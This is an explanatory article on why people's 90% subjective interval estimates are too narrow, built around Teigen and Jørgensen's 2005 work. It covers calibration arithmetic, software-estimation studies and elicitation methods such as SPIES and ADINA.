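# Why 90% Intervals Can Feel Only 50% Certain: Teigen and Jørgensen on Interval Estimates

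## How to check a 90% interval: requested confidence, felt confidence and hit rate

A subjective interval estimate is a range that someone gives for a number they do not know, together with a probability that the range contains it. For example, a builder might be 90% sure that a job will take between 30 and 50 days. Psychologists have compared such ranges with the true values since the 1960s and have usually found them too narrow for the stated probability. In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) added that people may give their own 90% intervals a 50% chance of being right, or less. Checking an interval therefore requires three numbers: the confidence requested, the person's confidence in the finished range, and how often such ranges contain the true value.

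A person who gives a 90% interval is claiming a 90% chance that it contains the true value, given what they know. One outcome cannot show whether that claim was justified, since even a perfectly calibrated person misses about one time in ten. Out of a hundred such intervals, about ninety should be hits, meaning they contain the true value.

The confidence level of a confidence interval computed from a sample describes the procedure, which would produce intervals that contain the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. As Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) stress in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, the theory gives no probability that the one interval a researcher has computed contains the true value. A subjective interval, in contrast, is a probability statement about one particular range.

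### The terms, on a drive to the airport

A friend asks a traveller how long her drive to the airport will take, and wants a range that she is 90% sure is right. She answers 40 to 60 minutes. The 90% is the *requested confidence*, and the task is *interval production*, because the friend sets the probability and the traveller supplies the bounds. The friend then asks how likely the drive is to take between 40 and 60 minutes. This is *interval evaluation*, because the bounds are given and she supplies the probability. Her answer, say 50%, is her *felt confidence*. If she has learned nothing about the traffic between the two questions, the two percentages should match.

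The friend could instead have asked for a rough range without giving a percentage, and the answer would be a *free-choice interval*. With an *exclusion question*, the friend would ask for a time that the drive is unlikely to exceed, or one that it is unlikely to fall below, rather than a range that it will probably fall within.

Any one drive gives a hit or a miss. Over many drives, the share of her ranges that contain the true time is her *hit rate*, which studies of AI models call coverage. *Calibration* is how closely her stated probabilities match how often her statements turn out true. If her ranges contain the truth less often than the confidence attached to them implies, she shows *overprecision*. The term comes from *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, in which Moore and Healy (2008) separate three things that researchers had all been calling overconfidence. A traveller who thinks she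 drives faster than she does overestimates herself, and one who wrongly thinks she drives better than most people overplaces herself. She can be overprecise without making either mistake, and her best guess could even be too pessimistic while the range around it is still too narrow.

"The confidence attached to them" could mean the 90% that the friend asked for or the 50% that the traveller would admit to. Most studies have used the requested figure.

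### How often people are right, and what expertise changes

A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time, but McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put the usual hit rate at about 50%, with results typically between 30% and 60%. Most of the studies behind those figures asked students about things they had no reason to know, such as the gestation period of an Asian elephant, so people who know the subject may do better.

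McKenzie and colleagues recruited 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 IT professionals. Everyone gave 90% intervals for the same 40 numbers, half about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group were experts on one half and novices on the other. The researchers told participants to expect about four of their 40 intervals to miss the correct number.

Half of the questions had a percentage as their answer. On these, the experts' intervals contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The experts did know more, since the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the true values, but they also gave narrower intervals, and the two effects roughly cancelled. An interval contains the true value when its midpoint is off by no more than half the interval's width, so someone who learns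 enough to halve their errors, and also halves their widths, has the same hit rate as before.

The other questions asked for quantities, such as the number of personal computers shipped worldwide in 2001. The experts did somewhat better on these, with intervals that contained the true value 43% of the time, against 36% for the students, but both rates were far below 90%. The experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their intervals were not narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students didn't make their intervals wide enough because the IT figures were so large, averaging over 27 billion. They regard the result as an exception, though they did not test this explanation.

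These people were answering questions about a field they knew, not making estimates as part of their jobs. The few studies of professional estimates that McKenzie and colleagues review mostly found hit rates that were no better. Specialists and novices predicting exchange rates a day or a week ahead both had hit rates between 40% and 56% for their 90% intervals. A group of auditors came much closer, with 93% hits for 98% intervals, but they had received detailed training in probability distributions and a chance to revise their answers, so their expertise may not explain the result.

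When McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to another 136 students, those students expected experts' intervals to hit about 75% of the time and novices' 48%. Their guess was close for novices but far too high for experts. One likely reason is that width is easier to see than a hit rate. A house valuation of $480,000 to $520,000 looks more useful than one of $200,000 to $800,000, and many people would still prefer it after the house had sold for $525,000. A client would have to keep a record of a valuer's 90% ranges to learn that they fail half the time.

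### Two parts of the shortfall

A low hit rate on its own does not tell anyone what went wrong. The traveller may hold mistaken beliefs about traffic. Or she may hold reasonable beliefs and have answered the request for a 90% range with a range she considers 50% likely. Felt confidence separates the two:

requested − hit rate = (requested − felt) + (felt − hit rate)

The first bracket measures how much the person's interpretation of the request differs from its wording, and the second measures their overconfidence relative to how confident they felt.

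In an invented example, someone gives ten 90% intervals and, before seeing the answers, says she expects six to contain the truth, but only four do. The total shortfall is 90 − 40 = 50 percentage points, all of which a conventional study would record as overconfidence. However, 90 − 60 = 30 of those points come from her reading of the request, and 60 − 40 = 20 come from overconfidence in her own terms. Dorst and Mandelkern, in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, describe a real study in which people gave ten 90% intervals and on average expected six to be right.

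The same four hits would mean something else from other people. If she had expected nine, the whole 50 points would be overconfidence in her own terms. If she had expected four, none of it would be, and her only fault would be handing over 40% intervals under a 90% label. That is still a serious fault if somebody builds a factory on them. But the cure is different, because she could have given better 90% intervals without learning a single new fact. (Either bracket can also be negative. Someone who expects six hits and gets eight is underconfident in her own terms and still falls 10 points short of the request.)

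The split assumes that the later answer better reflects what the person believes, but being asked "how sure are you?" may itself prompt second thoughts. There is evidence for the assumption, however. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, varied the requested confidence and found that people's confidence in their intervals did not change with it. If so, the requested figure is a poor measure of what people believe. Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson (2003), in *Confidence Interval Estimation Tasks and the Economics of Overconfidence*, found that asking for frequencies and paying for accuracy cut measured overconfidence by about 65%. They concluded that the response format produced a large share of it.

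### What ten intervals can establish

Ten questions make a convenient self-test, and the table below shows how much the result can prove. If each interval independently has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k hits is C(10, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from ten. The middle column gives sums of these chances, and the right-hand column gives the same sums for someone whose intervals each have a 60% chance of containing the truth.

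| Hits out of ten | Chance of that many or fewer if the true rate is 90% | Chance of that many or fewer if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26% | 95% |
| 7 | 7% | 83% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.015% | 17% |

Eight hits out of ten 90% intervals are no cause for concern. Seven are weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow. With six or fewer, that is a reasonable conclusion, because a calibrated person would score that low only about one time in 80.

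In the invented example, four hits out of ten practically rule out a true hit rate of 90%, but not one of 60%. A person whose true hit rate is 60% will score four or fewer about one time in six, so the 20 points of overconfidence relative to her own prediction might be bad luck. Luck can't explain the 30-point gap between the 90% requested and the six out of ten she predicted, because that gap doesn't depend on how many hits she scored. Ten questions can therefore show that someone's 90% intervals are not 90% intervals, and her prediction shows straight away whether she thinks so herself. But ten questions are too few to show much about how well she estimates her own hit rate.

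Passing a ten-question test is weaker evidence than failing it. Someone with a true hit rate of 75% will get seven or more hits on 78% of attempts and may be reassured. Forty questions are a better test, since a calibrated person would get 31 or fewer hits (78% or less) only about 1.5% of the time. These figures assume that misses are independent. That is close to true for ten drives on ten ordinary days, but much less so for ten drives during one snowstorm, which could delay them all.

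### How much wider to go

Suppose the traveller accepts that her 40 to 60 minutes is a 50% range. How wide should her 90% range be? If her belief about the drive follows a normal distribution centred on the middle of her range, there is an exact answer. A central range that holds probability c leaves (1 − c)/2 in each tail, so its upper bound sits at the point with probability (1 + c)/2 below it. Write z(p) for that point on the standard normal curve. The width then has to grow by

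z((1 + target)/2) ÷ z((1 + felt)/2)

Under a normal distribution, raising an interval's hit rate from 50% to 90% requires making it about 2.4 times as wide (z(0.95)/z(0.75) = 1.645/0.674). Going from 60% to 90% requires about 1.95 times the width. These factors are large because the normal curve is thin in its tails, so extra width there captures little extra probability. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) give the reverse case in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, where narrowing a 95% interval by 17% lowers its chance of a hit only to 90%.

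Widening intervals based on felt confidence corrects only for how the person read the request. The woman with four hits in ten felt 60% sure, so she would nearly double her widths. If her errors are also normally distributed, that would raise a true hit rate of 40% to about 69%. To reach 90%, she would have to use her hit rate in the formula instead of her felt confidence, which gives a factor of 3.1. She would want far more than ten past intervals before trusting that factor.

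The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, proposes a correction of this second kind. He assumes that an ordinary person's intuitive 50% range contains the true value 33% of the time, so he multiplies its width by about 1.5, and he suggests tripling the result for a 95% range. He advises starting with the intuitive range and correcting it afterwards. People who have heard that intervals tend to be too narrow may already have widened theirs, and widening them again would make them too wide.

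This calculation assumes a symmetric normal belief, and the airport drive shows how easily that assumption fails. Stretching 40 to 60 minutes by 2.4 around its midpoint gives roughly 26 to 74. The lower bound may be quicker than an empty road allows, while the upper bound leaves little time for an accident on the motorway. Driving times are skewed because they have a minimum but no maximum. For positive quantities, Gelman recommends calculating on the log scale, which means widening by ratios instead of differences. The traveller's range then becomes about 30 to 80 minutes, with most of the added width above 60 minutes. That is better, but the log scale doesn't account for speed limits, so she may still want to raise the lower bound by hand.

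Even when the belief is symmetric, the widening needed depends on the shape of the tails. If every value within some limits seems equally likely, going from 50% to 90% takes only 1.8 times the width. It takes 6.3 times the width under a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails that one of Gelman's readers thought was closer to real errors. Gelman sent the idea to the psychologist Jon Baron, who doubted that any mathematical fix would work consistently. The factor of 2.4 is best treated as a first proposal, which the person then checks by answering an evaluation question: how likely is it that the drive takes between 30 and 80 minutes? If the traveller says 75%, the range is still too narrow by her own account.

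## What the 2005 experiments found, and what later tests add

### Producing a range and then judging it

In the experiments that gave the 2005 paper its title, Teigen and Jørgensen asked people to estimate unknown quantities by giving ranges at a set confidence level. One of the quantities was the population of Spain, according to Rinne and Mazzocco. Teigen and Jørgensen then asked how likely each range was to contain the true number. When asked for 90% ranges, people could be 50% confident in them or less, and the ranges contained the true number even less often than that.

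Later authors disagree about who rated the ranges. Rinne and Mazzocco write that the participants rated their own. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, cite the 2005 paper among several on question formats and describe a design in which other participants did the rating. If other participants did it, a low rating may only mean that they knew less about Spain. The main result doesn't depend on who did the rating, because later experimenters asked people about their own ranges and also found that their confidence did not follow the level requested.

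The abstract of the 2005 paper contains no sample sizes, interval widths or hit rates for the separate experiments, and it gives experiment numbers only for the last two results. The best indirect guide to the sizes involved is a companion paper on software projects, which Teigen and Jørgensen wrote with a colleague.

### Nearly the same width at 50% and at 99%

Teigen and Jørgensen also found in 2005 that the width of people's intervals stayed much the same whether the instructions gave high percentages, low percentages or verbal levels of confidence. This helps make sense of the low confidence people felt in their intervals.

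In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken ran a simple version of this test. They gave 105 computer science students a short introduction to confidence levels and a brief description of a programming task similar to ones the students had done before. Each student estimated the minimum, most likely and maximum number of hours the task would take. The students were in four groups, and their instructions differed only in the confidence level. To compare fast and slow programmers, the researchers divided the width of each range by the student's most likely estimate, so a relative width of 0.8 around an estimate of 100 hours means a range 80 hours wide.

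| Requested confidence | Students | Median width | Width needed if the 50% group was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The last column assumes a normal distribution. On that assumption, the 99% group's ranges should have been almost four times as wide as the 50% group's, but they were slightly narrower. By the same calculation, if a width of 0.8 held half the probability, a width of 0.7 would hold about 44%, regardless of the percentage in the instructions.

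The students never wrote the program, so hit rates can't be calculated. Their estimates also ranged from under 10 hours to over 1,000, and with such varied answers, a modest effect of the instructions could go unnoticed in groups of about 26, though a fourfold one hardly could. A more serious limitation is that each student saw only one confidence level. Jørgensen and colleagues expect that most developers would give a wider range for 99% than for 50% if asked for both. People know that 99% is more than 50%, but they seem to lack a sense of how wide a 99% range should be when they have nothing to compare it with.

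Interviews with software professionals in the same project suggest how this happens. Many had thought little about the confidence level when they gave a minimum and a maximum. Some saw these as absolute limits, and others as "almost certain" ones.

Three industrial projects had used a verbal instruction, asking for ranges that the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside. Across 49 activities, the hit rates for the three projects were 33%, 44% and 21%. Computer science students who gave 90% ranges for their course projects had an average hit rate of 62%, and their ranges were about twice as wide relative to their estimates. This doesn't show that a percentage works better than words, because the students had learned about overconfidence in their course and nobody expected them to know exactly how long the work would take.

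### Why a 50% request looks better

If people give ranges of nearly the same width whatever confidence level is requested, their hit rate should hardly change either, and measured overconfidence will depend mostly on the level requested. Suppose someone's ranges contain the truth 45% of the time regardless of the request. A researcher who asked for 90% ranges would record 45 points of overconfidence, and one who asked for 50% ranges would record 5. The lower figure wouldn't reflect better judgement, because the 50% request just happened to be close to the person's usual hit rate. Teigen and Jørgensen found this pattern, with high overconfidence for 90% intervals and less for 50% intervals.

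Free-choice intervals also produced less overconfidence than 90% intervals, because people did not have to meet a set confidence level. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, describe the finding as a benefit of letting people assign their own confidence to an interval. This helps anyone who has to use the answer, because a range labelled with the person's actual confidence of 55% is safer to rely on than the same range labelled 90%, although changing the label does not make the range more likely to contain the truth.

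Mandel and colleagues also report that Budescu and Du (2007) found 90% intervals too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. People would produce this pattern if they gave equally wide ranges whatever confidence level was requested. If those ranges contained the true value 70% of the time, the hit rate would be 20 points too low for 90% intervals, correct for 70% intervals and 20 points too high for 50% intervals. The result therefore doesn't show that people are especially good at 70% intervals. On harder questions, ranges set the same way might have a hit rate of 45%, and then even the 50% intervals would be slightly too narrow.

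Budescu and Du's finding supports the claim that people respond too little to the requested confidence, which is weaker than the claim in the 2005 paper. It does not prove that the width was constant. Hit rates of 80%, 70% and 60% would fit the same description, and they would come from people who widened their ranges for higher requests, but not by enough.

### Experiments 4 and 5: two ways to get wider ranges

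Changing the percentage had little effect, so Teigen and Jørgensen used exclusion questions in Experiment 4. Participants gave "improbable" upper and lower values instead of a range that probably contained the answer. This made the intervals wider.

In principle, the two kinds of question can describe the same range. A 90% interval with equal tails leaves a 5% chance of a value above it and a 5% chance of a value below it, so a person could find it by looking for the probable values or by ruling out the improbable ones. But many values are neither. The traveller driving to the airport may think 40 to 60 minutes is likely and anything over 90 minutes is improbable. She wouldn't call 75 minutes likely or improbable, so it falls outside her range when a friend asks how long the drive will probably take, but inside it when the friend asks what time she is unlikely to exceed. If most people have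 in-between values like this, an exclusion question will put them inside the range.

In Experiment 5, as Mandel and colleagues describe it, one group gave both a lower and an upper bound in answer to a single question, a second group gave only a lower bound, and a third gave only an upper bound. The bounds given separately were farther apart than those given together. One possible explanation is that people who gave only one bound couldn't look at the whole range and decide it was embarrassingly wide. Mandel and colleagues prefer the explanation that people who consider one bound at a time retrieve more varied evidence, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

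Other researchers have compared the formats by having each person give both bounds, with mixed results. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a study of 80% intervals in which ordinary ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and ranges built from two separate bounds 57%. Haran and colleagues asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to predict the high temperature a month ahead. Ranges built from separate bounds averaged about 33 degrees Fahrenheit wide, compared with 24 for ordinary 90% ranges, but both formats contained the actual temperature 74% of the time. Eight very wide answers account for much of the extra width, which may be why it didn't improve the hit rate. A few enormous ranges raise the average width a great deal and the hit rate very little, so average width can be a misleading measure of improvement.

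Comparing these formats also requires matching the probabilities. If a person is 90% sure of each bound separately, 10% lies beyond each end, so the two bounds enclose an 80% interval. A 90% interval requires 95% confidence in each bound.

### Measuring people against their own confidence

If people give equally wide intervals whatever confidence level they are asked for, their felt confidence shouldn't change with that level either, and Langnickel and Zeisberger found that it didn't. Judged against their own confidence, people were moderately overconfident, and the results were coherent. The conventional score judges them against the requested level instead, so it rises and falls with the level the experimenter chooses.

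Langnickel and Zeisberger also found that perceived confidence varied a lot between people, which the conventional measure ignores. Two investors with the same hit rate get the same score, even if only one of them is mistaken about how much she knows. They report that the two measures agree only to a limited extent and correlate with different personal characteristics. This is a problem for finance researchers who use interval production to identify overconfident people and then study their behavior, because some of those people may simply have ignored the confidence level they were asked for.

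Besides collecting intervals, Cesarini and colleagues asked people how many of their own intervals, and how many of their peers', they expected to be right. They also tried repeating the task and paying for accuracy. Asking for these counts and paying for accuracy together reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%, which would shrink a gap of 50 points to about 18.

Part of such a fall would occur even if nobody changed their ranges, because a frequency measure leaves out the gap between the confidence level requested and the hit rate people expect. Payment might have a more useful effect by making people think harder about the bounds or about how many of their ranges are correct. The combined figure doesn't separate these effects, so it is poor evidence that money alone would correct narrow intervals.

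Software professionals have shown a similar contrast between the two tasks in their ordinary work. In *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, Jørgensen found that when they produced 90% ranges, their hit rate was 74%. When they judged limits set for them, their average confidence was 88% and their hit rate was 87%.

### Do people prefer a useful answer to a safe one?

Some people asked for a 90% interval give a range they consider no better than a coin toss. One explanation is that they want the range to be informative as well as accurate. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster argued in the 1990s that people who give a range are balancing these two aims. Dorst and Mandelkern use the population of the United Kingdom as an example. "Between 1 million and 1 billion" is certain to be right but gives the listener almost no information, while "between 60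 and 80 million" is much more informative but more likely to be wrong. In most conversations the second answer is better. On this account, participants in an experiment give the kind of range that would be useful in everyday conversation. Cesarini and colleagues reached a similar view, attributing their participants' deep aversion to broad intervals to a socially rational trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

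This would explain how people can give narrow ranges and then admit to low confidence in them without having changed their minds. They would have been trying to be useful when they gave the range, and to give an honest probability when asked how confident they were.

Jørgensen and colleagues looked for the same preference among people who receive estimates. They showed 37 software professionals with some experience of managing projects the records of two imaginary developers, who had made the same best guesses for five tasks but given different 90% ranges. For one task with a best guess of 10, one developer gave a range of 8 to 12 and the other 2 to 20, and the actual figure was 5. The narrow ranges contained the actual effort for three of the five tasks, and the wide ranges for four. When asked whose estimates they would prefer as a project manager, 35 of the 37 chose the developer with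 the narrow ranges. Twenty-nine thought this developer knew more about how to do the work, and only one thought the other did.

A perfectly calibrated developer would get three or fewer hits in five tasks about 8% of the time, so the professionals had only weak grounds for distrusting the narrow ranges. Still, almost nobody wanted the wide ranges, even though they had done better.

In a second comparison the two developers gave identical ranges, again with three hits out of five, but one claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%. Of the professionals, 15 chose the confident developer, 14 chose the modest one and the rest were undecided. So a manager thinks much less of a developer who admits doubt by widening the range, but hardly any less of one who admits the same doubt by lowering the percentage. This is good evidence for Teigen and Jørgensen's conclusion that width and confidence are not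 interchangeable ways of expressing uncertainty, even though they may be equivalent in probability theory.

Developers seem to know this. One told the researchers that very wide ranges would look like "a total lack of competence" and preferred missing more often to giving meaningless ranges. Ranges that include the actual effort 90% of the time may need to be very wide. In one industrial project, they would have needed an average width of about 3.0 times the estimate, but the actual average was 0.35 times. For an activity estimated at 100 hours, that means a range 300 hours wide instead of 35.

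A reader of *The case for overconfidence is overstated* raised an obvious objection. The researcher asks people to widen their ranges only when a question specifically calls for 90%, not when they say what time they will arrive for dinner. In conversation, people may have good reason to prefer a 50% range because it is more informative, but a request for 90% specifies how much accuracy the listener wants, and a person who understands the request should comply.

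The reply was that most studies give participants no reason to comply, because they don't reward true 90% intervals, and that suitable rewards are hard to design. The simplest schemes do fail. If researchers pay for every hit, participants do best by answering every question with a huge range, such as zero to a trillion. Paying only for exactly nine hits out of ten doesn't solve the problem, because participants can give nine extremely wide ranges and one that is deliberately wrong.

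In theory, a scoring rule can make a 90% interval the participant's best answer. Under this rule, the participant loses 1 point for each unit of width and 20 points for each unit by which the true value lies outside the range. Raising the upper bound by one unit then loses 1 point for certain, but avoids losing 20 points if the true value is higher still. That is worth doing as long as the chance of a higher value is above 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so the best range leaves 5% beyond each end and holds 90% in between. Participants would have to work this out or take the experimenter's word for it, which is a lot to ask of people estimating a figure such as the population of Spain.

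The reply about incentives explains why participants might feel free to ignore the request, but it does less to explain why the width barely changes. People weighing accuracy against usefulness should give at least slightly wider intervals when asked for 99% instead of 50%, unless they give the number no weight. The programming students' intervals were no wider. It seems more likely that they never used the percentage, as the interviews also suggest, than that they considered it and decided a narrow range would be more helpful. Both may be true of different people, given how widely Langnickel and Zeisberger's participants differed in their confidence.

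A preference for useful answers can't explain all of the error either. People who knowingly give up certainty for a more precise answer should know roughly how much they have given up, so their confidence should match their hit rate. But Teigen and Jørgensen's participants had hit rates below even their reduced confidence, and Langnickel and Zeisberger still found moderate overconfidence after they stopped judging people's intervals against the requested confidence level.

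## How to ask for an interval, and how to train people to give one

### Why judging a range goes better than producing one

A preference for informative answers doesn't explain all of the error. The psychologists Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson have proposed another cause, which would narrow people's ranges even when they are honestly trying for 90%. In their naive sampling account, people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative of all such cases. In *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), they stress that people accurately describe the cases they recall but don't allow for how few there are.

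*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) explains the steps with the population of Burma. A woman who doesn't know the figure remembers that Burma is in Asia and recalls the populations of, say, four other Asian countries. If a researcher asks her for a 50% range, she picks bounds that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of her sample, perhaps 25 and 60 million. If the researcher asks how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, she counts how many of the countries she recalled fall in that range. If one of the four does, she answers 25%.

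Counting cases in a sample of four can only give 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, but over many questions the answers that are too high roughly balance those that are too low. The errors in produced ranges don't balance, because a few cases usually spread less widely than the whole group and often sit to one side of the group's centre. For samples of four from a normal distribution, Hansson and colleagues calculate that the smaller spread alone cuts the hit rate of a 50% range to 39%, and that off-centre samples lower it further, to 34%.

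Suppose she wants to be certain and stretches her range to include every country she recalled. If she recalled n countries, Burma is as likely as any of them to have the largest or smallest of the n + 1 populations, so it falls outside her range with probability 2/(n + 1). Her "100% range" will contain Burma's population half the time if she recalled three countries, 60% of the time if she recalled four and 75% if she recalled seven. She would need to recall 19 to reach 90%. Hansson and colleagues simulated the process on 188 countries and also got a hit rate of about half for samples of three.

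Some independent evidence suggests that people work from such small samples. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found that they could predict people's point estimates better by assuming that people recall a few cases when asked, limited by short-term memory, than by assuming that they use a stored picture of the whole distribution. This limit might explain why the IT professionals McKenzie and colleagues tested did little better than students, since an expert may know hundreds of cases but recall only a few at a time.

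Hansson and colleagues had 20 students each give 120 ranges for the populations of countries, at the 50%, 75% and 100% levels. Another 20 students judged how likely those ranges were to contain the true figure. The judges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the producers. In two further experiments, reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that judging ranges instead of producing them almost eliminated overconfidence. The producers in the 2003 experiment did give wider ranges for higher percentages, unlike the programming students described above, but each of them had answered at all three levels and so could compare their answers.

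The account also implies that someone who checks her own range by recalling the same countries she built it from will learn nothing, because she will count them inside it again. Hansson and colleagues accept that the difference between the tasks would vanish if producers and judges retrieved identical samples, and suggest that a partial overlap explains their judges' remaining 10 points. A colleague should therefore judge a range better than the person who just produced it. If no colleague is available, the producer could try to think of new cases before answering, though the experiment did not test this.

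### Take the person's own range and ask how sure they are

The easiest improvement is to stop specifying a percentage. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step method on experts in 2010. In this method, the person gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and then the probability that the true value lies between the two bounds.

Suppose the organiser of a public lecture expects 80 to 200 people, with a best guess of 120, and is 60% sure of the range. She can tell the caterer that it is a 60% range, so he knows she sees a 40% chance of a number outside it. If he needs a 90% range, she has to widen it. Users of the method commonly multiply the distance from the best guess to each bound by the target confidence divided by the stated confidence, here 90/60 = 1.5, which gives 60 to 240. That rule is exact only if she thinks all the values are equally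 likely. Using a factor of 1.95, based on the normal distribution, gives 42 to 276.

She should then estimate the chance that the true number falls below the new range and the chance that it falls above it. If she sees a 1% chance of fewer than 42 people and a 14% chance of more than 276, she has an 85% range, with nearly all of the remaining 15% above the upper bound. She needs to raise the upper bound, and she could safely raise the lower one too.

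Mandel and colleagues tested whether it helps to give the bounds before the best guess, as the method prescribes. In three experiments, 550 people answered 18 questions each. Half gave their best guess first and half gave it last. The order did not affect the width of the ranges, the confidence in them or the hit rate, and putting the bounds first made the best guesses only slightly more accurate.

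The participants were also still overconfident. They were between 71% and 77% sure of their ranges on average, and after the researchers rescaled every range to 80%, the hit rates were 65%, 67% and 62%. However, the confidence scale started at 50%, so anyone who felt less sure than that couldn't say so. Because many people in the 2005 experiments put their confidence at 50% or lower, a scale for this question should start at zero.

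### Ask for each bound separately

In the study mentioned earlier, from *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) found that asking for the two bounds separately raised the hit rate of 80% ranges from 39% to 57%. One question asked for a number that the person was 90% sure was below the answer, and the other asked for a number that the person was 90% sure was above it.

Soll and Klayman argue that separate questions help because people search their memory once for each bound and so find more varied evidence. On the sampling account, a second search doesn't raise the hit rate by itself. If the woman recalls four countries for the upper bound and four new ones for the lower, Burma still has a one-in-five chance of being above the highest of the first four and the same chance of being below the lowest of the second four, so her hit rate stays at about 60%. Separate questions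 will help only if thinking about a high bound brings unusually high cases to mind.

Asking for each bound separately may not always help. In Haran and colleagues' Pittsburgh experiment, separate bounds did no better than ordinary ranges. The same people answered in both formats, though, and some may have repeated their answers, since 63 of the 103 were right both times and only 26 were right in just one format. Separate questions take almost no extra effort to ask, but they may not produce a gain of 18 points.

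### Fix the range and ask for the probability

For software projects, Jørgensen recommends that someone other than the estimator choose limits that matter for the plan or the bid. A manager would name a figure, such as 2,000 hours, and ask how likely the work is to exceed it, instead of asking for a maximum at 90% confidence. The answer also gives her the chance of losing money at a particular price, which a 90% maximum does not. In *Uncertainty Intervals Versus Interval Uncertainty*, Jørgensen and Teigen present this kind of question as an alternative to asking for a minimum and a maximum.

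Jørgensen tested the idea on 29 experienced software professionals, who learned the actual effort after every task. About half produced 90% ranges. The others judged a range fixed at half to double their own best estimate.

| Tasks | Hit rate of produced 90% ranges | Average confidence in fixed ranges | Hit rate of fixed ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training projects | 58% | 83% | 83% |
| Tasks 1–10 | 64% | 73% | 67% |
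| Tasks 11–20 | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| Tasks 21–30 | 81% | 71% | 73% |

The people judging fixed ranges were close to calibrated throughout. Jørgensen thinks the question fits how they remember past work. A manager who recalls that about one project in ten overran by more than 50% can put the chance of such an overrun at 10%. To give a 90% maximum, she would have to find the overrun that only one past project in ten exceeded, then apply it to the new estimate.

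In his field study of 70 real projects, Jørgensen asked how likely the work was to take more than half the estimate and, separately, how likely it was to take less than double. The average confidence of 88% therefore refers to one limit at a time. With a 12% chance of missing each limit, the professionals were only about 76% sure of the whole range. If the 87% hit rate also counts limits one at a time, 17 of the 23 projects (74%) fell inside the whole range. The 90% ranges that estimators produced on the other projects had the same hit rate, so only the stated probability would have improved.

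The fixed range did not help people tell risky projects from safe ones. Confidence in a fixed range predicted the size of the estimation error no better than the width of a produced range did, and both correlations were about 0.26. Someone who says 72% about every task, when 72% of tasks fall inside the limits, is perfectly calibrated but does not help a manager see which tasks to worry about. In *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, Jørgensen therefore argues for measuring how informative estimates are as well as how well calibrated they are.

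The person who sets the limits can also bias the answer. A manager who asks, "You don't think it could take more than 1,700 hours, do you?" gives the estimator a number to anchor on and a reason to agree.

### Adjust the range until the probability fits

Asking about fixed limits produces a probability, but some users need a range at a particular confidence level. Winman, Hansson and Juslin devised ADINA (adaptive interval assessment) for this purpose. As Haran and colleagues describe it, the person sees a range around a starting value, which may be her own guess, a peer's or a random number, and says how likely the range is to contain the answer. If her probability is below the target, the next range is wider, and if it is above, the next range is narrower. With a target of 90%, the lecture organiser might give 60% to the range 80–200, 80% to 60–240 and 90% to 45–280, where the procedure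 would stop.

Ranges from ADINA showed less overprecision than ranges that people produced directly. But if the sampling account is right, ADINA should tend to stop somewhat too early. The organiser judges each range by a handful of remembered lectures, so her answers will vary by chance, and the procedure ends as soon as one of them reaches the target. For example, a range with a true 60% chance of containing the outcome will contain all four of four remembered cases 13% of the time. Asking a second person to judge the final range would be a sensible check.

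### Spread 100% over every possible answer

The most laborious method is SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), which Haran and colleagues developed. The person sees the whole scale divided into bins and assigns each bin a probability, so that the total is 100%. To get a 90% range, a program starts with the most likely bin, adds neighbouring bins until one more would take the total past 90%, and then adds the fraction of the next bin needed to reach 90%.

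In the Pittsburgh experiment, ranges from SPIES contained the actual temperature 88% of the time, compared with 74% for both ordinary ranges and separate bounds. In a second experiment, people predicted the temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead. SPIES ranges were right 74% of the time and ordinary 90% ranges 29%, but only 24 people gave ordinary ranges. In a third, 334 people estimated the years in which twentieth-century US presidents were first elected. SPIES ranges contained the correct year 77% of the time and ordinary ones 54%.

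The midpoints of SPIES ranges were no more accurate than those of ordinary ranges in any of the three experiments. In the third, SPIES ranges were twice as wide, averaging 36 years against 18. If errors were normally distributed and everyone had doubled an ordinary range, the hit rate would have risen from 54% to about 86%, so it isn't clear that filling in bins achieved more than widening ordinary ranges would have. The form's design also affects width. In the Washington experiment, people given 20 bins produced narrower ranges than people given 10. They used more bins, but not enough to make up for each bin being narrower.

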